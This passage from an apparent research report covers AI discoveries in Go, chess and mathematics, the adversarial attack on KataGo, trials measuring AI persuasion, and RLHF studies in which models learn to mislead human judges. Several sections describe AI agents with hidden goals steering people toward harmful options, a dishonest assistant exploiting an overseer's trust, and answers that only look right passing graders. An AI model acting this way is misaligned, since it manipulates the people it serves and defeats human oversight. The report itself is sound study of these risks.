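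Chaos therefore protects people better against exploits aimed at one person's specific decision than against those aimed at a large group. Someone trying to sell more of a product or swing a close election needs to shift only a few people in every hundred, and it doesn't matter which ones. Getting a particular engineer to approve a particular program on a given day requires a much stronger effect, unless the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time, provided the engineer did not notice the earlier failures.

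## What AI found in games and mathematics that people had missed

AI systems have found good moves and answers that professional Go players, chess grandmasters and research mathematicians all overlooked. Someone who misreads a picture shown for a fifth of a second may only need a longer look, but these experts study the same problems for decades, share records of what has worked, and win money or fame by spotting what their rivals missed.

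### Go after AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Move 37 of the second game astonished Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it. Lee said the experience made him "question human creativity."

Go teachers used to warn against invading a corner early in the game, because the opponent gets a strong wall of stones facing the centre. Later versions of AlphaGo invaded corners early and often, and professionals soon began to copy them.

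In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the quality of 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each of the first 60 moves of a game, they used KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. The quality of human play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply.

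The team also found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had recorded before. After 2016, these new moves came earlier in the game and were better. Before AlphaGo, a new move scored 0.61 points lower on the team's quality index than a familiar one, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was 0.09.

Professional Go players apparently learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions, rather than only memorising the programs' moves. Move quality rose even among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21 about 99% of games no longer match any recorded sequence.

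One weakness of the study is that it used KataGo to evaluate play. Players who train with such programs may score better partly because they have picked up the programs' style. This probably doesn't explain much of the rise, since KataGo uses the same evaluations to beat professionals, but its evaluations of some positions are badly wrong.

The old advice about corners fits the definition of a blind spot. Professionals misjudged a whole class of moves and were confident enough to teach the mistake to their students. They could see the value of the moves once a program had played them and won, but they had not found it on their own.

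### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be found in its neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned and human players had not.

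AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, which the program uses to compare possible continuations. The researchers took continuations it preferred and others it rejected, then searched for a small set of the numbers whose weighted sum was consistently higher or consistently lower in the preferred continuations. They treated each such set of weights as a concept, meaning something that a good plan increases or avoids.

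Most of these concepts were useless or already known. The team removed 97.6% of them by keeping only those that an earlier version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples. It then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games described them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games, which left fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn 13 of the remaining concepts. Each first tried a set of puzzles, about four for each concept. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, without any verbal explanation, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing the continuations and 24 of 51 afterward. One grandmaster went from none out of 12 to five out of 12, while another improved only from six out of 16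 to seven out of 15. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's line first moved the bishop further up the board, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn advance weakened the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the idea "clever".

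Schut and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. No comparison group took the second set of puzzles without the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles, or from learning to expect strange moves. The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, reports that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. They had found the move but did not recognise that it was best. This is closer to a failure to check, although a chess player can usually find out whether a move is best by analysing the position further with a computer.

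### Playing for mistakes

AlphaZero is designed to find good moves against any opponent. Some other chess programs exploit weaknesses in human play. An ordinary chess program is poorly suited to odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. It chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, and against perfect replies every move loses.

The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, have trained networks for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, in which the program started every game without a knight. Each side had 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move. The program won 14 of the 18 games, drew two and lost two.

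The chess program wins odds games by playing moves that would be bad against a perfect opponent. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in these games, finding the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means sacrificing a couple more pawns. The program also avoids exchanging pieces, sometimes by retreating to worse squares, because exchanges simplify the game and give people fewer chances to go wrong. The program plays these moves because people respond badly to them, so they are exploits in the full sense.

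*How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black* describes how members of a strong Dutch chess club laughed when they heard about a version of the program that plays without its queen. They took turns against it in fast games and lost the first three. Even after ten defeats in a row, a player can easily blame each one on a single slip and never notice that the program is steering the game toward positions where slips are likely.

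People can learn to resist this kind of play, and the player who wrote that account eventually beat the knight-odds version. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Kacper Drozdowski, an international master, convincingly beat a version that started without either knight. The mistakes people make are also familiar, such as overlooking a threat when short of time, and any chess program can point them out afterwards.

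### How a weak program beat KataGo

Go programs have blind spots too. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and many professionals have used it as a training partner since 2019. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). This attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use the copy's network to predict its replies.

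The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule to prevent this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and it found a different weakness.

The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take more than an hour each time on a powerful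 home computer.

The attacker is so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs beat it. Yet a Go expert on the team learned its trick by studying its games and then, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. The expert won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The table shows how often newly trained attackers beat each defended program when it examined 65,536 positions per move.

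| Defence | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| Extra training on positions with rings | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The defences did help. After the nine rounds, for instance, another new attacker won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The defended programs also coped well with attacks they had already met, but they lost to rings of a slightly different size or shape, which a human player would handle just as easily.

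Tseng and colleagues suspect that learning from self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself never faces an opponent with different habits, so it can misjudge a kind of position for millions of games without losing because of it. Before 2016, human professionals similarly learned from one another and shared the same opinion about corners. For any learner, human or machine, great skill in common positions is therefore weak evidence of skill in rare ones.

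KataGo's defeat also shows that a generally weak system can exploit a much stronger one, as the LessWrong commenter suspected. But people have two advantages over KataGo. The copy under attack could not learn during the games, whereas a person who lost to a ring would watch for rings next time. An attacker also has no fixed copy of a person to practise against millions of times, so it would need a good model of a person instead.

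### An 87-year-old conjecture

Mathematicians can explore any idea they like without waiting for an opponent to try it, but they too can miss something for a very long time. *KI widerlegt 87 Jahre alte Mathe-Vermutung, mit einem einzigen Gegenbeispiel* (Kurmann, 2026) dates the Jacobian conjecture to 1939. The conjecture stood for 87 years before an AI model found that it was false.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some of these maps can be reversed to recover the original numbers, but others can't because they turn two different lists into the same one. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If it is never zero, the map can be reversed within a small enough region around any point. The conjecture was that a map whose determinant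 is the same non-zero number everywhere can also be reversed as a whole.

A spiral ramp in a car park shows why this might fail. Each small patch of the ramp matches a single patch of the floor plan, but cars on different storeys can be at the same place on the plan. The conjecture was, in effect, that polynomials satisfying the condition could never produce such a ramp.

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map that does. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. It turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

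- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the formulas send the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm this. At the second point, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Checking the determinant takes some calculus, or a few lines of code like those in Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution*.

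The counterexample was much harder to find than to verify. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The map has degree seven, so its highest-degree terms are products of seven variables, counting repeats. Its determinant could therefore have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them must cancel. A map of this kind has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each formula, so trying combinations at random would almost certainly fail.

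A day after the announcement, Tao published a post that explained most of the construction. The construction starts by multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A cubic of the form A × B × C can be split into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways: A × BC, B × AC and C × AB. Three different starting points therefore give the same result. The remaining steps ensure that the map can be reversed locally and that its inputs form ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify that last property by calculation but had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

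Mathematicians had clearly failed to find this, but it was not quite a blind spot, because they knew the question was still open. The same is true of Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on the model's result within weeks, so they could readily understand and use the idea once they had seen it.

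### Proofs that nobody has read

Some AI results are harder to verify. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with hundreds of other results. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture concerns problems in which many constraints must be satisfied at once. Roughly, the conjecture is that such problems can be extremely hard even to approximate poorly.

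The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". Even leading experts could not have determined that day, from reading alone, whether the proof was right.

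They did not need to, because OpenAI had also supplied a version for Lean, a proof checker. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the checker tests whether every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on how strange the idea is or how persuasively the author presents it.

Some of the other results had no Lean version. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and corrected 14 others. Readers can easily miss a wrong sign in a long paper, but a proof checker such as Lean will reject a proof that depends on one.

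People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they think it means. Suppose a company asks an AI system to prove that its software never reveals a customer's address. If the formal definition of "reveals" covers emails but not a log file that anyone can open, the proof checker could accept a valid proof even though the software leaks addresses through that file. Reading the definitions is still much easier than reading the whole proof.

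Many examples of failures to find come from Go, chess and mathematics, partly because each has a way to settle who was right. A game has a winner, and anyone can work through a counterexample. Experts may have missed just as much in subjects without such a test, but nobody can list what they missed. The examples from games and mathematics are therefore poor evidence about failures to check, which are most likely to persist where no such test exists.

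Proof checkers will not help with most questions people ask AI systems, because few of them can be stated as theorems. If a town council asks whether a new bypass would be worth the money, a system might produce a long, fluent report with a mistaken assumption about traffic on page 40. No program can certify that the report is right, so the councillors have to judge it themselves.

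## Persuasion trials

An AI system built to get the bypass approved could focus on winning over the councillors, since no proof checker can settle the question for them. Researchers use randomised trials to measure how well AI systems persuade people. They ask participants for an opinion, randomly assign them to talk with a chatbot, a human persuader or neither, and then ask for the opinion again.

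In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes this prediction and argues that AI systems now out-persuade experts in studies but not in the real world. A system like the one Altman described would resemble the "otherwise sub-human" AI in the LessWrong question. But it could persuade people either by exploiting a weakness nobody knew of or by doing what good human persuaders do, only faster.

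### Champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled, well-paid human persuaders. Its four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a partner who argued for the proposal. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The table shows how many more points each group of human persuaders raised agreement than the neutral chat did, and how many more points AI raised it than each human group did.

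| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
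| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The humans had several advantages. The tournament began with 1,154 people and ran for four rounds. The debaters included four world champions, and the debaters chose the ten proposals that everyone argued for. The best performers in each expert group won up to £1,000. Yet no individual in the first two experiments was reliably better than AI. The best of them, a coached debater, shifted people's views by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with AI's average of 13.9. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked with AI came to support it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

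The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but they gained only about one point in persuasiveness, which could easily have been chance. Before coaching, the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points, measured the same way as the 4.1 in the table. Go professionals improved markedly once they could study a program's moves, but the debaters had much less success in copying what they saw the AI do.

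The fourth experiment tested behaviour by measuring small donations of real money. Eighteen canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

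### Thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour

AI's replies in the policy conversations averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. AI's lead over the coached debaters then disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

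The slower AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 increases persuasion about as much as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the team detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AIs.

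An average based on 13 groups can't prove that making more claims made the AI more persuasive, and the restriction changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims. But two other results support that explanation. When the team slowed the AI down, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about six. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

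Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the claims themselves. The first two are compatible with good judgement, at least if the claims are true. The third is a weakness that anyone who can produce long lists could exploit, but psychologists have known about it since at least the 1980s.

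### Training a chatbot to persuade

The same group had already studied what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK and 707 political issues. They compared four possible advantages:

- **Scale.** Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
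- **Later training.** Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart.
- **Personalisation.** Knowing about the listener added about 0.4 points. The models had at most the person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party.
- **Information.** An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out their experiences as some canvassers do, made the models *less* persuasive.

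One part of the study applied the surrogate method to conversation. The team trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the listener. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the persuasiveness of openly available models by 2.3 points. A small model that could run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

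The image experiments used a similar approach and found pictures that no photographer would have taken. In these trials, the main visible changes were that the chatbots made more claims and slightly more of them were false. That is some evidence against an easily found verbal trigger. But choosing the best of 12 ordinary replies is a very limited search. If only one in a million of the replies a model might write were strange but powerful, a sample of 12 per turn would almost never include one.

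### Claims that nobody checked

In the 2025 experiments, the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. When they told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the falsehoods do not seem to have been what persuaded people.

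Listeners in the 2026 experiments hardly noticed when persuaders were less accurate. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05, so differences in accuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the differences in suspicion. Inaccurate claims were also linked as closely as accurate ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

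This looks like a blind spot in this report's sense. People failed to tell true claims from false ones and did not compensate by distrusting claims they could not verify. However, the experiments gave them little reason to check anything, since they lost nothing by being wrong. They also had about 23 seconds per claim (37 claims in 14 minutes), including time to read and reply.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz, while a partner argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Human partners earned money for persuading them. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Those partnered with Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 82% right when it argued for the right answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. With human partners, the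 figures were 78% and 62%. So Claude was better than the paid humans at both informing and misleading people.

People learned to resist Claude, though. Its lead over human partners in persuading people began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question, mostly because people stopped accepting its wrong answers. When people stayed confident of a right answer that Claude had argued against, they later agreed with Claude less often (61% of the time, compared with 73%). Their agreement with human partners did not fall in the same way. Epistemic vigilance therefore seems to work on a chatbot, but only after someone has caught it being wrong, which requires knowing the answer to at least one question.

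Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude won partly by using words that express total confidence, such as "completely". This can't fully explain AI's success elsewhere, because the AI persuaders in the 2026 experiments used fewer such words than the humans did and still won.

### Arguing for a conspiracy

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether true claims have an advantage in persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive as this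 one in both directions. People rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that debunked it.

Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. People were also much more willing to post publicly against a theory after a conversation debunking it than to post in favour of a theory after one promoting it, perhaps because sharing something false can damage a person's reputation.

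Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points without significantly weakening the debunking. Sometimes the chatbot started listing true facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. When it did defend the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Someone who looked up each fact would find it true and might never discover the missing context.

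After a chatbot had promoted a theory to people, the researchers told them that it had misled them, and a second chatbot corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This suggests that people had failed to find the errors themselves, since they changed their minds once they were shown them. But the researchers had also told them which chatbot to believe, which nobody does outside an experiment.

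### With and without psychological tactics

If people have weaknesses that rational argument doesn't exploit, a chatbot given a list of manipulative tactics might influence them more than one without it. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They asked 233 people to choose between products or between ways of handling an emotional problem, with advice from one of three AI agents. The first was meant to help, the second had a hidden goal of steering people toward a harmful option, and the third had the same goal and a set of established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

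In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the plain manipulative agent and 41.5% with the one that had tactics, compared with 12.8% with the helpful agent. In the purchases, they did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative agent and about a third with the helpful one. The agent with tactics affected people's ratings of the products somewhat more than the plain manipulative agent did, but affected their ratings of the ways of handling problems somewhat less.

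The tactics may also have made people more suspicious. After the purchases, 29% of people who had talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the plain manipulative agent. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from tactics, and the choices were hypothetical. The plain agent could also have used charm or urgency without being told to. But Sabour and colleagues found no clear sign that a chatbot needs to be given psychological tactics to steer people, and every tactic on their list was already familiar.

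Flattery did not seem to change minds either, at least within one conversation. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people discussed the merits of feminism aloud with a language model. The model was ingratiating in nearly every conversation, but its degree of ingratiation had no detectable link to how far opinions moved, though it did affect how people felt about the conversation. Opinions moved in favour of feminism even when the researchers had not told the model to take a side, so a chatbot can influence people without anyone intending it to.

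### After the conversation

Most of the effect of these conversations fades. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people in their first three experiments to rate their opinions again, and 2,782 did. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

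Brief persuasive effects can still do lasting harm, because a person can change a vote or transfer savings within minutes. Similarly, an overseer's mistaken belief might do harm even if it lasts only for the day they approve an AI system. But because the effects fade, a single conversation is unlikely to permanently change most people's minds.

Repeated influence might last longer. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment on this. The researchers chose universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, partly because it can be raised in so many conversations. A single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against people's existing view moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about a third of the typical spread in opinion, but eight weeks of covert attempts had little effect. That fits the finding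 about claims, because a chatbot that hides its purpose has few chances to present 37 arguments.

In the other trials, researchers paid people to sit and listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that turning persuasive ability into influence outside such studies may be much harder. Simon also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The trials blur this distinction because a listener could inspect any one of the AI's claims, but not all 37 before the next reply arrived.

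Some people won't be persuaded at all. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) analysed transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Their paper, *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, describes how the most committed believers resisted. Several treated the chatbot as gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." These people judged the speaker before the argument, which is usually sensible, but here it protected a false belief.

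### Is there a ceiling?

If persuasion has a natural limit that good human persuaders already approach, even a very intelligent system would be only slightly more persuasive than they are. Noughts and crosses has such a limit, since people can easily learn to play it perfectly. Chess leaves far more room for skill, and programs now play it far better than people do.

Sceptics think persuasion, like noughts and crosses, leaves much less room for exceptional skill than chess does. Skill tends to go furthest where rules are fixed and feedback is quick and clear, but social life is noisy and people adapt to whoever is trying to influence them. Famous politicians usually rise once, in circumstances that suit them, and few could repeat it in another country. Successful salespeople depend heavily on finding the right customers and making many attempts. A campaign that starts to work gives its rivals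 a reason to try harder. People have also had far more practice at persuasion than at proving theorems.

The trials give this view some support. World-class debaters moved people only 3.6 points further than random members of the public. By comparison, a chess grandmaster would beat a random member of the public essentially every time. Within each group, persuaders differed very little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

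AI's known advantage may also be reaching its limits. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. If the logarithmic pattern held, another four points would take about 114 claims, or one every seven seconds of a 14-minute conversation. Few people could read that fast, let alone think about what they read. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated that a chatbot with the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, which is much more than the average of 9.4 in their experiments but still far from controlling what people believe.

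People who expect superhuman persuasion reply that an AI could combine the skills of many different people. A preacher, a salesman and a favourite teacher may each win over listeners whom the others can't. Suppose 20 such persuaders each succeed with a random 5% of the population, independently of one another. A system that could imitate them all, and knew which one to imitate for each listener, would succeed with about 64% of people, using only techniques that humans already use.

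That calculation depends on knowing which approach suits which listener. The small benefit from personalisation is only weak evidence against it, because nine facts and a short statement of opinion are much less informative about a person than years of private messages would be. The trials also did not include cult leaders or great preachers, who work on people for months and surround them with other believers.

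Another reply is that a slight edge would be enough. A canvasser can hold perhaps 30 such conversations in a working day, while an AI system could hold millions. If only one in 100 of them changed how someone voted months later, ten million conversations would change 100,000 votes. But it would be hard to get ten million people to have the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages in digital media vary far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. Rival campaigns could also use the same systems, and much of the effect might then cancel out.

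A third argument is that an AI system may not need to be eloquent if people already trust it. Suppose a minister has relied on an AI assistant for a year, and it has been right about hundreds of small things. It also summarises the reports the minister has no time to read. When it recommends a policy, the minister may agree without much argument. A dishonest assistant could exploit this deference, even if some people would not call it persuasion.

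The evidence on trust is mixed. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. The persuaders in nearly all these trials were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so the results provide little evidence about an adviser who has earned someone's trust over a year.

The two sides partly define "persuasion" differently. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) counts deception, building relationships and inventing new ideologies as persuasion. Under a definition that broad, a low limit on debating skill would not imply a low limit on influence. The trials are fairly good evidence that there is a limit to how persuasive a single text conversation with a stranger can be, and that AI is better than the best humans tested, but not enormously so. They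 are much weaker evidence of a limit on what a trusted system could do over months.

### What an unknown exploit would look like

To show that an AI system had found a previously unknown weakness in human thinking, a trial would need results that a large but ordinary advantage in persuasion could not explain.

Researchers would first have to match the AI and human persuaders on speed, length, number of claims and confident wording, and check whether the AI was still more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, matching speed and length alone removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters.

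Researchers could then reword the successful messages without changing their meaning. Most arguments, good or bad, should remain about as persuasive. If the effect disappeared when a few harmless-looking words were replaced and returned when they were restored, something other than the argument would be causing it. It would be stranger still if the same words made messages more persuasive on unrelated subjects, such as pensions and political parties.

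Experts on persuasion could also read pairs of messages and guess which had persuaded people more. If the experts did no better than chance while a surrogate model was usually right, the model would have learned something about people that the experts had not. As a final test, researchers would show the experts and the listeners exactly what had happened and see whether any of them could explain it.

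Any such discovery would need testing on new people. If a program tried 10,000 useless messages, about 500 would seem to work by chance at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

No trial so far has reported a result like this, but none was designed to look for one. The researchers mostly told the AI persuaders to present facts, and they mostly measured average effects. If some sequence of words moved one person in 100 by 50 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by half a point, well within the margin of error of the 2026 experiments.

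## Studies of people judging AI work

When a company uses people's grades to train a model, the model produces more of whatever the graders approved, including any mistakes they failed to notice. In the persuasion trials, participants' opinions did not change the chatbot.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people grade a model's answers or pick the better of two. Because people are slow and expensive, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those grades. They then adjust the first model over many rounds so that its answers earn higher predicted grades. The reward model is therefore a surrogate model of human judgement, much like the surrogates researchers used to design misleading photographs.

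Developers run this search to make the model more useful, and being right is often the easiest way to get a good grade. But if a question is too hard for the model to answer and for the grader to check, an answer that only looks right can get as good a grade as a correct one.

### Average and selected error

Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of questions. Someone who asks 20 random questions will get at least one wrong verdict 18% of the time (1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18), which is good enough for many purposes. But the judge is wrong on 10,000 out of a million possible questions, and a process that keeps searching until it finds an error the judge approves can succeed every time.

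Selection also makes a judge's approval less reliable as the work gets harder. Let a be the share of a system's answers that are right, and f the share of its wrong answers that the judge approves by mistake. If the judge approves every right answer, the share of approved answers that are wrong is

(1 − a)f / (a + (1 − a)f)

The table shows the result for a judge who lets through only 1% of wrong answers.

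| Share of the system's answers that are right | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

The judge is equally careful in every row. On the hardest questions, hardly any answers are right, so most of the answers the judge approves are wrong.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this effect in mathematics. A model kept trying each problem until a judging program accepted an answer, and human experts then rechecked a sample of the accepted answers. Of these, 28% were wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. When two language models did the rechecking instead, they marked only 24% and 13% of the answers in the last group as wrong, so they missed many of the errors that the experts found.

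### What training on approval did to human judges

In the best-known experiment on people, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a problem.

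For the passages, the team tried two reward models. One predicted how people had graded arguments of this kind, and the other predicted the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The team rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

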